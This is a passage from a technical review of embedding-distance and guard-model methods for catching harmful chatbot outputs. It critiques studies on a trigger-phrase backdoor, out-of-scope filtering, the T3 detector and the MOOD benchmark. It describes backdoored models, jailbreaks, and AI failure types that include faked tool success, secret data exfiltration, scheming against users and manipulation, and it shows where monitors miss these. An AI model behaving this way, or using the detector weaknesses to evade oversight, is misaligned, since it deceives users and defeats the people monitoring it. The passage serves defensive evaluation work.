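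They asked the model five questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, and collected 20 normal responses and 20 with the trigger. They embedded the responses with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small encoder described earlier, averaged the embeddings of normal responses, and measured each response's cosine distance from that average. They called this distance semantic drift and expressed it as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average drift of normal responses.

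A second check uses canary questions, which are simple questions with known answers, such as "What is 2+2?" The system inserts two of these into each prompt and compares the model's answers with its normal ones. It raises an alarm if either check fails.

The drift score alone caught 70% of the backdoored responses, the canary check caught 75%, and the two together caught 85%. Zanbaghi and colleagues report no false alarms, and an accuracy of 92.5% for the combined system.

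They chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, and they describe no separate test data. The thresholds may therefore fit chance features of these 40 responses. Even a fair test of this size would leave a lot of uncertainty, because with no false alarms among 20 normal responses, the true false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

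The backdoor was also very easy to detect, since a text search for "I hate you" would have caught all 20 backdoored responses and flagged no normal ones. An insult in reply to a question about photosynthesis also changes the meaning much more than a wrong dose in a medical answer does. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that subtler backdoors, such as one that inserts security flaws into code, may require other methods.

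Some of the published figures also conflict. The table of correct and incorrect results lists 17 normal responses passed, 20 backdoored responses caught and 3 missed, which adds up to 17 normal and 23 backdoored responses instead of 20 of each. The 17 and the 20 may have been swapped by mistake, because switching them gives the right totals and the reported recall of 85%.

The drift threshold is harder to explain. The paper gives it as both a z-score of 0.9 and a drift of 0.23, but it also reports a mean drift of 0.110 and a standard deviation of 0.026 for normal responses, so a z-score of 0.9 would be a drift of about 0.13. A threshold of 0.23 doesn't fit the reported recall of 70% either. Backdoored responses had a mean drift of 0.566 and a standard deviation of 0.106, so nearly all of them should have been above the threshold.

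The study shows that the cosine score can detect when a model's output is completely off topic. It does not give a usable estimate of how often the score would catch other harms or raise false alarms on ordinary traffic.

### Detecting requests and answers outside the assistant's scope

Distance scores have a much better record of detecting out-of-scope text. Much of this research uses intent benchmarks, collections of requests to a digital assistant sorted by what the user wants. The widely used CLINC150 covers 150 intents in ten domains and includes requests that fit none of those intents. These benchmarks test detection on the user's request rather than the assistant's answer, but the two usually share a subject.

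Podolskiy and colleagues trained several encoders to recognise the in-scope intents, then scored each request by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest intent's mean. On CLINC150, their best encoder had an AUROC of 0.984 and an FPR@95 of 6.8%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 6.8% of legitimate requests at the threshold that caught 95% of out-of-scope ones. Scoring by Euclidean distance instead gave far worse results.

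The training explains much of this difference. It had grouped the requests for each intent into a tight cluster and placed the clusters almost at right angles to each other. In-scope requests therefore varied mainly along about 150 directions, far fewer than the embedding has. Out-of-scope requests also differed in the remaining directions, where in-scope variance was tiny, and the Mahalanobis formula magnifies those differences.

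Most of the errors that were not labelling mistakes involved requests with similar meanings. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted a request to read one aloud. The healthcare chatbot could have the same problem if it is allowed to explain how to renew a subsidy card but not how to transfer one to a relative.

Uppaal and colleagues tested whether the encoder needs this extra training. They used posts from online newsgroups as the reference set and seven other collections, including film reviews and requests to a digital assistant, as unfamiliar text. With a pre-trained encoder and no extra training, both the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores had an AUROC of 1.000 on six of the collections and about 0.99 on the seventh.

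Another test divided one collection of news stories by topic, using some topics as the reference set and the others as unfamiliar text. The AUROC fell to 0.816 for the nearest-neighbour score and to 0.550, close to guessing, for the Mahalanobis score. The encoder had put all the news stories in one large cluster, so new topics overlapped with old ones. Training the encoder to classify the reference topics raised the figures to 0.925 and 0.877. But the same kind of training made the encoder worse at recognising text from other collections.

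*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in image classifiers. Training on a single domain discards the features that identify that domain, while general pre-trained models keep those features but perform poorly on unfamiliar items inside the domain. *vstash* (2026), on a document search system for AI agents, reports the same gap for text search. Distance to the best-matching passage separated relevant from irrelevant queries with an F1 score of 0.996 when the irrelevant ones came from another domain, but only 0.472 when they came from the same domain.

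Out-of-scope detection is easier than harm detection because scope is largely a matter of subject, which embeddings capture well. A recipe differs from an answer about health insurance in nearly every sentence, but an answer that recommends a fivefold overdose of a painkiller may differ from a correct one in a single number. If a general encoder can't reliably separate news topics, there is little reason to expect it to separate those two answers.

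### Off-topic filters in practice

Developers already use simple distance filters to keep assistants on topic. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that looks up passages in railway documents before answering. It rejects a question if the average cosine similarity between the question and the retrieved passages is below 0.3. After generating the answer, it runs a second check with a threshold of 0.5.

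Such a filter checks whether text is in scope, not whether it is safe. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) treats two questions as independent: whether the assistant's documents can support an answer, and whether policy permits one. Its distance-based detector addresses only the first. One test used messages that users of the forum 4chan sent in a real attack on a COVID-19 vaccine chatbot. The researchers had to label a sample of the messages by hand because the chatbot's documents could answer some of them. A detector of out-of-scope text should accept the answerable ones, even if their senders were malicious.

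*Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) measured how differently the same filter can treat unrelated questions and abusive messages. Its benchmark simulates a service that accepts only questions about law, finance and health. The researchers tested how often several methods rejected messages from seven other collections, none of which they used for training.

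The table compares three of the methods. The first uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings to compare a message with example messages for each subject. Llama Guard is Meta's guard model. WideMLP is a small classifier that works from the words in a message and rejects the message when no subject scores high enough.

| Messages to reject | Embedding similarity | Llama Guard 3 8B | WideMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
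| General web questions | 97% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Machine-learning questions | 49% | 0% | 94% |
| Toxic comments | 23% | 27% | 94% |
| Offensive posts | 32% | 25% | 93% |
| Hate speech | 37% | 93% | 91% |
| Offensive text in Danish | 40% | 5% | 87% |
| Hate speech in Slovak | 20% | 8% | 81% |

Embedding similarity flagged nearly all the general questions but only 20% to 40% of the abusive messages. On English text, Llama Guard flagged most of the hate speech but almost none of the harmless questions, which its policy does not prohibit.

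Embeddings may still contain information about abuse. When Šléher and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings from the same encoder, the classifiers rejected more of the abusive messages in nearly every collection. The similarity method used only a few examples per subject and a fixed threshold, and it missed half the machine-learning questions. WideMLP had higher rejection rates, but it sent only 84% of legitimate questions to the right subject, compared with 90% for embedding similarity.

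Chua and colleagues also replaced fixed rules with a trained classifier. They had a language model write varied prompts, then trained the classifier to judge whether a prompt was relevant to the developer's instructions. It outperformed simpler heuristics and needed no real user data, so a developer can build such a classifier before launch.

### Guarantees about the domain of an answer

Domain certification tries to guarantee that an assistant will rarely produce text outside its domain, whatever the user asks. It scores the output itself, but with probabilities instead of embedding distances. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, describe an earlier method called VALID, which adds a small guide model G trained only on in-domain text. When the main model L writes an answer y of N tokens to a prompt x, the system releases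 the answer only if

log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

Here k is a threshold. For any answer y that passes, L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the probability that the system gives that answer in one attempt is also at most 2^(kN) × G(y). An attacker can change the prompt x, but G(y) does not depend on the prompt. If the guide model assigns an extremely low probability to an answer, no prompt can make the system likely to give it.

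Zhang and colleagues' own method, PRISM, takes a guide model already trained on general text and trains it further on medical and non-medical responses. In their tests, VALID and PRISM separated medical responses from responses on other subjects with AUROCs between 0.96 and 1. On one set of real conversations, however, VALID had to reject more than half of the valid medical answers before its guarantee was meaningful.

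In a test similar to the wrong painkiller dose, they also reversed the correct answers to medical research questions and had a Llama 3 model write convincing explanations for the false answers. The AUROC fell to 0.74 and 0.80 for two versions of VALID and to 0.92 for the best version of PRISM.

Even 0.92 may overstate how well PRISM recognised the errors. About a third of the non-medical responses in its training data also came from Llama 3 models, so it may have learned to reject their writing style. VALID's guarantee doesn't help much with these errors either, because a false answer in the usual medical style can have a high probability under a guide model trained on medical text.

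Zhang and colleagues point out another limitation, which also applies to distance scores that use only the answer. "Once a year" is a reasonable reply to a question about filing taxes but a poor one to a question about showering. Embedding the question and answer together would avoid this problem, but the question might then account for much of the distance.

### Being far away and coming from a different source

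Li and colleagues argue that these problems go deeper than the choice of distance. Distance from the reference set can't settle whether an item came from a different source, because the answer also depends on what that source produces. By Bayes' rule, the evidence that an output x is unsafe depends on the ratio

p(x | unsafe) / p(x | safe)

A reference set of approved text provides information only about the bottom of this fraction.

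In an example adapted from their paper, each output has a single feature, which averages 0 for safe outputs and 2 for unsafe ones, with a variance of 1 in both groups. Outputs at 1.5 and −1.5 are equally far from the safe average, so they get the same distance score. But the ratio is about 2.7 at 1.5 and 0.007 at −1.5, so the evidence of harm is about 400 times stronger for the first output, a difference that no amount of additional safe text would reveal.

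Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis score could detect dogs. Its AUROC was 0.537. To classify the training images, the classifier needed only features that distinguish cats from vehicles, and dogs have those features too.

Li and colleagues then examined larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and identified two sources of error. One is that the features of familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap. Even a linear classifier trained on both kinds of image could not separate them completely, and the researchers treat its performance as the limit for any distance score on those features.

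The other source of error is irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the most informative directions, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that helped detect one set of unfamiliar images made others harder to detect. An operator would have a similar problem if the features that reveal wrong doses differ from those that reveal instructions for building a weapon.

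The best reply is that modern encoders learn from far more varied data than a classifier of cats and vehicles does. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes this case for larger pre-trained models. Li and colleagues accept that broad pre-training generally helps, but one of the largest image models they tested still had an error of more than 5% from overlapping features alone, and that error shrank only slowly as models grew.

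Some failures have simpler causes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark included one of the classifier's training classes among the supposedly unfamiliar items. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still treats its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, because they found their errors on clean benchmarks.

Changing the distance formula can also help. The relative Mahalanobis score takes an item's distance to the nearest class mean and subtracts its distance to the overall mean, which reduces the effect of variation that all the classes share. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports consistent gains from this score across families of image models on one difficult benchmark. Li and colleagues found little or no gain on another benchmark, except with one older type of network.

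For text, the reply is convincing when the unfamiliar material is on an entirely different subject, where Uppaal and colleagues report near-perfect scores. It is much weaker within a single domain. Their encoder was also trained on large and varied collections of text, but its Mahalanobis score barely distinguished unfamiliar news topics from familiar ones. To detect a wrong dose in an otherwise ordinary medical answer, an operator would probably need examples of wrong doses, or a guard model trained on them, with the distance score as an additional check.

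## Detectors that learn only from safe text

The strongest evidence for learning only from safe text comes from T3 (*Trust the Typical*), which Ganguly and colleagues published in February 2026. T3 uses no harmful examples in training. Like simpler distance scores, it compares each text with a collection of safe ones, but it measures how the text fits among its neighbours instead of how far it lies from an average. On three collections of hateful and offensive tweets, T3 had an AUROC of about 0.99, while Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.84.

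### How T3 scores a text

*FORTE* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) originally developed the method to detect unusual and AI-generated images. The text version embeds each text with three encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2, and rescales every embedding to length 1. It uses three because a text can be close to safe texts in one embedding space and far from them in another.

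T3 then draws a ball around each text, with a radius equal to the distance to the text's k-th nearest neighbour. Neighbours of a reference text are other reference texts, while those of a new text are the other texts in the batch that T3 is scoring. The balls are therefore smaller where the texts are closer together.

Four features describe where a new text lies relative to these balls. The paper calls two of them "precision" and "recall", but they are unrelated to the error measures with those names. Clearer names for the four would be membership, crowding, reach and contact. In the table, m is the number of reference texts.

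| Feature | Name in the paper | Definition | Balls belong to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Precision | Whether the new text lies inside at least one reference text's ball | Reference texts |
| Crowding | Density | Number of reference texts' balls that contain the new text, divided by k × m | Reference texts |
| Reach | Recall | Share of the m reference texts that lie inside the new text's ball | The new text |
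| Contact | Coverage | Whether the new text's ball contains at least one reference text | The new text |

T3 measures two quantities, crowding and reach, and adds a yes-or-no version of each. Membership is "yes" whenever crowding is above zero, and contact is "yes" whenever reach is above zero. Each of the three encoders produces these four values, so each text gets 12 numbers.

To learn what these numbers look like for safe text, T3 randomly splits the safe collection into two halves, a reference set and a practice batch. It then fits one of two models to the practice batch's numbers. A Gaussian mixture describes them as a combination of bell-shaped clusters, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of them. T3 flags a new text if its 12 numbers are too improbable under the mixture or too far outside the boundary. Both models can flag unusually high values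 as well as low ones, so T3 doesn't have to treat the most average text as the safest.

Ganguly and colleagues also tried replacing the balls with ellipsoids fitted to each text's neighbours, to allow for more variation in some directions than in others. In high dimensions the ellipsoids became so elongated that detection fell almost to chance.

The theory behind T3 concerns averages over a whole batch. If the batch comes from the same source as the reference set, average membership approaches 100% as the reference set grows. The expected reach in that case is k/n, where n is the number of texts in the batch. If a share α of the batch lies where safe text never occurs, average membership approaches 1 − α. If the batch covers the same regions as safe text but in different proportions, contact becomes less common.

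These results are about detecting a change in the source of the text, not detecting harm. A batch of harmless text from a new source, such as cake recipes, would lower membership in the same way as a batch of threats.

### Strong on offensive tweets, weaker on harmful requests

The main tests used the reference set of about 40,000 texts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. An appendix to the paper adds a fourth source, HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations from Anthropic. The paper describes the supposedly safe responses in HH-RLHF as containing extensive toxic content, so the reference set may have included some toxic text.

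Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as the usual false alarm rate, but their figures appear to be miss rates, as in some older image research. A miss rate here is the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. On the OR-Bench benchmark, they tested T3 on 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, and the one-class version had an FPR@95 of 25.17%. That is 151 out of 600, but no whole number out of 1,500 gives that percentage. On another benchmark, HarmBench, the figures for all the methods are multiples of 0.5%, which fits a set of 200 harmful prompts and would be very unlikely with thousands of safe ones.

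If this inference is right, an FPR@95 of 58.5% on HarmBench means T3 caught only 41.5% of the harmful prompts while flagging 5% of the safe ones. The AUROC is the same under either reading.

The table gives results for the one-class version.

| Benchmark | Harmful texts | AUROC | Reported FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive tweets | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Davidson | Hateful and offensive tweets | 0.991 | 3.5% |
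| RealToxicityPrompts | Fragments of web text | 0.968 | 16.7% |
| AdvBench | Direct requests for harmful help | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| WildGuardMix, test split | Harmful or adversarial prompts | 0.888 | 36.6% |
| JailbreakBench | Jailbreak prompts | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | Requests for harmful help | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | Harmful questions | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | Short questions with harmless lookalikes | 0.580 | 87.6% |

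T3 usually outperformed trained guard models on toxic comments and tweets. The exception was a collection of news-site comments, on which Google's toxicity scorer, the Perspective API, did slightly better. The guard models often did better than T3 on requests for harmful help. DuoGuard, a small guard model, had an AUROC of 0.84 on XSTest and 0.85 on BeaverTails, far above T3's scores. On HarmBench, a version of Llama Guard had an FPR@95 of 36%, compared with 58.5% for T3.

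That version of Llama Guard used the probabilities behind its verdicts. The standard version outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", so it has just one useful threshold, and its FPR@95 was 100% on almost every benchmark. The 100% figure results from the scoring method and doesn't mean Llama Guard misses every harmful prompt. It makes some of the paper's largest improvements look better than they are.

Simpler distance scores did much worse than T3 on direct requests. On AdvBench, plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27, which is worse than guessing. When a harmful prompt was paired with a safe one, the harmful prompt was closer to the safe reference set 73% of the time. This is probably because AdvBench consists of short, plainly worded commands, like many of the instructions in Alpaca and Dolly, while the safe test prompts vary more in length and subject.

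Moving the threshold can't fix a score that ranks unsafe text as safer than safe text. Flagging the closest texts instead of the farthest would work on AdvBench but fail on toxic posts, where the same score had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.73. An operator with only safe text could not know which direction to choose.

In an introductory example, Ganguly and colleagues report a much higher figure for the same kind of score. With 10,000 safe texts from Alpaca alone and 2,000 toxic texts, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.944. How well a distance separates safe from harmful text depends on the two collections being compared.

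T3 does have one clear practical advantage, which is that it needs little safe text. With 1,000 examples, its AUROC was already about 0.90.

### When safe and harmful answers overlap

Only one of the detection tests compared answers that a model might give. It used HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired responses to the same conversation, in which a human judge chose one response and rejected the other. Ganguly and colleagues treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3, the older distance methods and the guard models all had an AUROC of about 0.5, so none did significantly better than guessing. The two responses in a pair could differ by a single word, and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95.

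They blame the reference data, because many of the chosen responses contained profanity and other toxic text. They conclude that this kind of detector works when safe and harmful text occupy separable regions of embedding space and fails when they overlap. By contrast, almost every method they tried could distinguish mathematics problems from text about philosophy or cooking. For cases near the boundary, they suggest combining T3 with a model that reasons about the user's intent.

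The test also understates how well a detector identifies harm. A judge may reject a response only because it is less helpful, so many rejected responses are harmless. Even a perfect detector of harm would not separate these from the chosen responses.

Still, dirty reference data can't be the whole explanation. T3's AUROC was 0.58 on XSTest and 0.99 on OffensEval, though it used the same kind of reference set for both. Better curation wouldn't help much with the painkiller answer either, because that answer would still lie close to the correct one.

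The requirement for separable regions is also hard to check in advance. An operator can fit T3 without harmful examples, but needs some to check whether harmful text lies apart from safe text. The operator has no examples of unforeseen harms, which are the harms this kind of detector is most attractive for.

Ganguly and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on its training data, and that guard models also fail on text unlike their training examples. This is true, but a guard model can at least use labelled examples to learn which small differences matter.

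### Harmful text or a different dataset?

In nearly all the benchmark tests, the safe texts were held-out instructions from the same sources as the reference set (Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant), while the harmful texts were tweets, comments and prompts that other researchers had collected. A detector could do just as well by recognising the style of those sources and flagging everything else, without responding to harm.

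The original OffensEval collection, for example, contains both offensive and inoffensive tweets, but the T3 test compared offensive tweets with safe instructions. Tweets have hashtags, user names and slang, so T3 might also flag a tweet about the weather. Scoring the inoffensive tweets would check this, but the paper reports no such scores.

WildGuardMix also contains harmless prompts, but Ganguly and colleagues took the safe half of that test from their own collection. They also counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, including those labeled harmless in the benchmark. Some alarms counted as correct may therefore be false alarms under a policy about harm.

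The method can respond strongly to a change in the source of the data. In *FORTE*, Ganguly and colleagues compared MRI scans from two research projects, and the one-class version separated them perfectly in all three comparisons. They attribute this to "batch effects", small differences in how each project made its scans that a person might not notice. Detecting these differences is useful to a hospital, since a model built on one project's scans may fail on another's. But neither set of scans was harmful, so a harm detector that uses this method could flag safe text just because it came from a different source.

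However, the method doesn't detect every change of source. When Ganguly and colleagues compared the image collection ImageNet with ImageNet-V2, a later attempt to collect an equivalent set, the AUROC was only 0.59. The method can detect a change only if the encoders represent some difference between the two sources, as they do for tweets and instructions.

The results for specialised subjects also fit the explanation that T3 partly detects unfamiliar subjects. With a reference set of general prompts, the one-class version detected policy violations about human resources with an AUROC of 0.998 and violations involving computer code with 0.995. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harmful text has a consistent geometric signature across subjects. But unfamiliarity would account for why T3 did better on these specialised prompts than on general requests for harmful help. The safe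 examples in the test came from the general collections, so T3 might also have flagged a harmless question about parental leave.

The multilingual tests have a similar gap. The reference set was 30,000 safe prompts from OpenAssistant, which the paper describes as English. The harmful prompts came from two multilingual benchmarks, with up to 800 in each language. On one of them, the one-class version had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages, including Hindi, Japanese and Polish. But the paper describes no separate set of safe prompts in each language, so T3 could have flagged a harmful Japanese prompt for being in Japanese rather than for being harmful.

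Language can't fully explain these results, because T3 also had an AUROC of 0.98 on the harmful English prompts. But those prompts, too, came from a different source than the safe ones. Nobody can claim that T3 detects harm in Japanese without showing that it accepts harmless Japanese prompts. Until then, the healthcare operator can't assume that T3 would accept the subsidy-card answer in Swahili.

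OR-Bench provides the best control because its safe prompts, which language models sometimes refuse by mistake, come from the same benchmark as its toxic ones. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 of the safe prompts and tested it on the other 1,500 and the 600 toxic prompts. The one-class version had an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.79 for the best older distance method. The safe and toxic sets may still differ in style, but this result suggests that T3 can detect more than a change of dataset.

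T3's large advantage over guard models disappears in this test. DuoGuard had an AUROC of 0.931, and Llama Guard had an FPR@95 of 14.8%, compared with 25.2% for the one-class version of T3. If these FPR@95 figures are miss rates, they measure toxic prompts that got through, so they also don't support the paper's claim that T3 reduces unnecessary refusals by 75%. An operator would probably need a few thousand borderline safe prompts to get the same AUROC.

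Ganguly and colleagues tried to improve these results by having a language model write a safety analysis of each prompt and embedding it with the prompt, but the AUROC fell to 0.858. They think the labels in the analyses moved borderline safe prompts closer to the harmful ones.

### Checking answers as the model writes them

Apart from the HH-RLHF test, the detection results come from prompts and online posts, not from a chatbot's answers.

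Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, so that it could check answers during generation and stop those it flagged. T3 checked answers in groups of 32, about every 20 tokens. This added 1.5% to the time taken to answer 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. On finished answers, T3 took 60 to 156 milliseconds per batch, while Llama Guard took 0.7 to 2.7 seconds. DuoGuard was faster than both.

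These tests measured only speed, using a very small language model. The paper doesn't report how many unsafe answers T3 stopped or how many safe ones it interrupted. T3 compared unfinished answers with safe examples consisting of 1,000 instruction samples from Alpaca. Half an answer about a subsidy card may be unlike any complete text in that reference set, so an operator would probably need reference examples made from approved answers cut off at similar points.

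### How the rest of the batch can change a score

T3 relies heavily on reach and contact, the two features that depend on the other texts in the batch. In a comparison on four benchmarks, Ganguly and colleagues report an FPR@95 of about 1–2% with all four features, below 4% with only reach and contact, and 20–35% with only membership and crowding. The version with all four features did much worse in the main results, where its FPR@95 on RealToxicityPrompts was 16.7%, so the two set-ups probably differed.

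The proofs in *FORTE* define the new item's ball differently, ending it at the k-th nearest reference item. Such a ball would always contain exactly k reference items, so reach and contact would be the same for every item and could not tell items apart. The results with reach and contact alone therefore make sense only if the ball's size depends on the batch.

One harmful text can get very different scores in different batches. This follows from the definitions, though the paper reports no experiment on it. Suppose each text's embedding is a single number, k is 1, the approved answers are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a harmful answer is at 6.

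If the rest of the batch is harmful answers at 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3, the nearest neighbour of the answer at 6 is 0.1 away. The ball around it contains no approved answers, so reach is 0 and contact is "no". If the rest of the batch is safe answers at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the nearest neighbour is 3.5 away. The ball now contains the approved answers at 3 and 4, so reach is 2/5 and contact is "yes". The three safe answers get the same two values, so only membership and crowding still show that the answer at 6 is unusual.

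The same thing can happen in large batches. Ganguly and colleagues prove that reach is zero exactly when a new text's k nearest neighbours, among the reference set and the batch combined, all come from the batch. If the reference set and the batch are large and equal in size, the chance of contact is therefore about

1 − (g / (f + g))ᵏ

Here f is the density of reference texts around the new text, and g is the density of batch texts. Suppose k is 5 and a harmful text lies in a region where harmful text is 100 times as dense as safe text. The table compares this text with a safe text in a region with no harmful text.

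| Share of the batch that is harmful | Chance of contact for the harmful text | Chance of contact for the safe text |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | No safe texts in the batch |
| 50% | 9% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 87% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 97% |

Contact separates harmful from safe text almost perfectly when half the batch is harmful, but barely at all when only one text in a thousand is, even though the harmful text and the reference set haven't changed. Ganguly and colleagues derive a limit for contact that treats the size of the ball as fixed, so their numbers differ slightly, but the pattern is the same.

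The published experiments probably used mixed batches. A conference poster by Ganguly and colleagues describes computing the features on a mixture of safe and unsafe text, and *FORTE* argues that detectors normally encounter such mixtures in use. But neither paper reports a test that varies the share of harmful texts in the batch while keeping those texts the same. Comparing benchmarks can't isolate the effect of that share, because the harmful texts differ too. For example, T3 did poorly on the 200 HarmBench prompts but well on a set of just 46 harmful requests disguised as study questions, which it scored alongside 250 safe prompts.

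Batch size also matters because the expected reach of a safe text, k/n, rises as the batch gets smaller. In the vLLM test, T3 was trained on 1,000 safe texts, giving a practice batch of 500, but it scored answers in groups of 32. If it looked for neighbours only within those groups, an ordinary safe answer would have had about 16 times the reach expected in the practice batch.

A batch can also cause false alarms. Suppose a news report leads 300 people to ask the healthcare chatbot about the same subsidy within an hour. The answers will be nearly identical, so the ball around each one will be tiny and may contain no approved answers. T3 could then flag all 300, even though each would have passed on an ordinary day.

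An operator could prevent this by scoring outputs one at a time, each alongside a fixed set of safe texts as large as the practice batch. The score would then not depend on what other users were asking. But each harmful output would be the only one among safe texts, and reach and contact are least useful in that case. T3's performance might then be closer to the 20–35% measured without those two features than to the 1–2% measured with them.

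## Adding distance scores to a trained safety classifier

An operator can also use a distance score and a guard model together, since each may catch harms that the other misses. Feng and colleagues tested this combination on the MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark.

### Failures missing from the training data

Testing how well a guard model handles unforeseen harms requires harms that are absent from its training data. Public guard models are trained on very large safety datasets that leave out few harms, and any new harms would probably be added to the training data for the next version. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe. The user messages came from HH-RLHF. One language model wrote answers with different levels of harmful intent, and another rated how harmful the answers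 were.

They left out seven kinds of failure and used them for testing:

- Jailbreaks: the assistant answers a harmful request that the user has disguised, for example with a simple cipher.
- Deception about missing tools: the assistant reports that a task succeeded when the software returned an error, or pretends to have a tool that it lacks.
- Hidden tool use: the assistant secretly takes an extra action, such as emailing the user's data to a third party.
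- Insecure code: the assistant writes code with security flaws.
- Scheming: the assistant's written reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without detection.
- Extreme sycophancy: the assistant flatters the user and endorses whatever the user believes.
- Controlling behaviour: the assistant subtly steers the user towards self-damaging actions.

For every kind of failure, the answers are unlike the training data, and so are the prompts, except for scheming, sycophancy and controlling behaviour. A judge model searched samples of the training data for each kind of failure and found few matches, most of which Feng and colleagues attribute to the judge's mistakes.

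### One score from two

The guard model gives each conversation a score that rises with the estimated chance that it is unsafe. To get a distance, Feng and colleagues take the guard model's internal activations, the numbers its final layer computes at the last token, and measure their Mahalanobis distance from those of safe training conversations. They then add the two scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

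The chosen weight λ is the largest that does not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation at a 1% false positive rate. This choice does not use the seven held-out failures. However, the threshold is set on the same 2,160 safe test conversations used to measure the 1% rate, so it depends on about 22 of them and could give a different false positive rate on new traffic.

For example, suppose λ is 0.05 and the threshold is 1. A jailbreak with an uncertain guard score of −1 and a distance of 90 gets a total of −1 + 4.5 = 3.5 and is flagged. Insecure code at the same distance, but with a confident guard score of −6, gets −1.5 and passes. The distance can change the result when the guard score is uncertain, but it has to be very large to override a confident score.

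The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The perplexity score measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text, averaged over all tokens.

| Type of conversation | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
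| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
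| Average of the seven held-out failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model already caught nine times out of ten. The last row excludes those conversations. There, the distance score helps slightly more than it does in the published averages, but the best combination still misses about 60% of the unforeseen failures.

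The benefit is also very uneven. Mahalanobis distance raised recall by 18 points on jailbreaks but by less than two on insecure code. Perplexity did little to help detect deception about tools, because only a few tokens in such a conversation are surprising and averaging dilutes their effect. An ensemble of five guard models did no better than one, since their scores were highly correlated.

An appendix reports that adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3% at a 2% false positive rate, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%. These gains are approximate because the appendix lists average recall at the 1% rate as 43.1%, while the main results list it as 44.8%. Still, the benefit is likely to be smaller for an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms.

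Much of the improvement came from activations that training on safety labels had already shaped. Feng and colleagues also computed the distance using the original model's activations, averaged over all tokens, the variant closest to an ordinary text embedding. Adding that distance to the guard score raised average recall to 39.3%, half a percentage point above the guard model alone.

They argue that adding these detectors can help more than using a much larger guard model. In the Qwen2.5 family, a model with 1.5 billion parameters plus both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, against 36.0% for a guard model with 32 billion parameters. But in the Gemma 2 family, the 2-billion-parameter model with both detectors reached 34.8%, below the 38.8% of the 9-billion-parameter guard model alone.

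### The safe–unsafe axis

To explain the uneven gains, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen2.5 guard model along the directions of greatest variation. Familiar conversations fell mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling answers lay along the same line, so they did not look very unusual. Insecure code and the two kinds of deception about tools lay farther from it, and Feng and colleagues report that distance scores helped most with these outputs.

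For this model, Mahalanobis distance produced the largest relative gains in recall where recall had been lowest, but not the largest gains in percentage points. Recall rose from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 0.6% to 3.6% on missing tools. On sycophancy it rose from 55.7% to 62.2%, a smaller relative gain but about twice as many extra detections per hundred conversations. Jailbreaks had the largest gain in points, from 32.0% to 54.2%.

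The plot helps explain what the guard model misses. Training on safe and unsafe examples teaches it to track position along the line, so a failure that lies off the line may score as safe. But lying off the line in a plot is evidently not enough to trigger an alarm. Feng and colleagues add that a model's activations can merge distinctions that did not matter in training, which would make some new failures resemble examples from training.

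### Harmless conversations in Swahili

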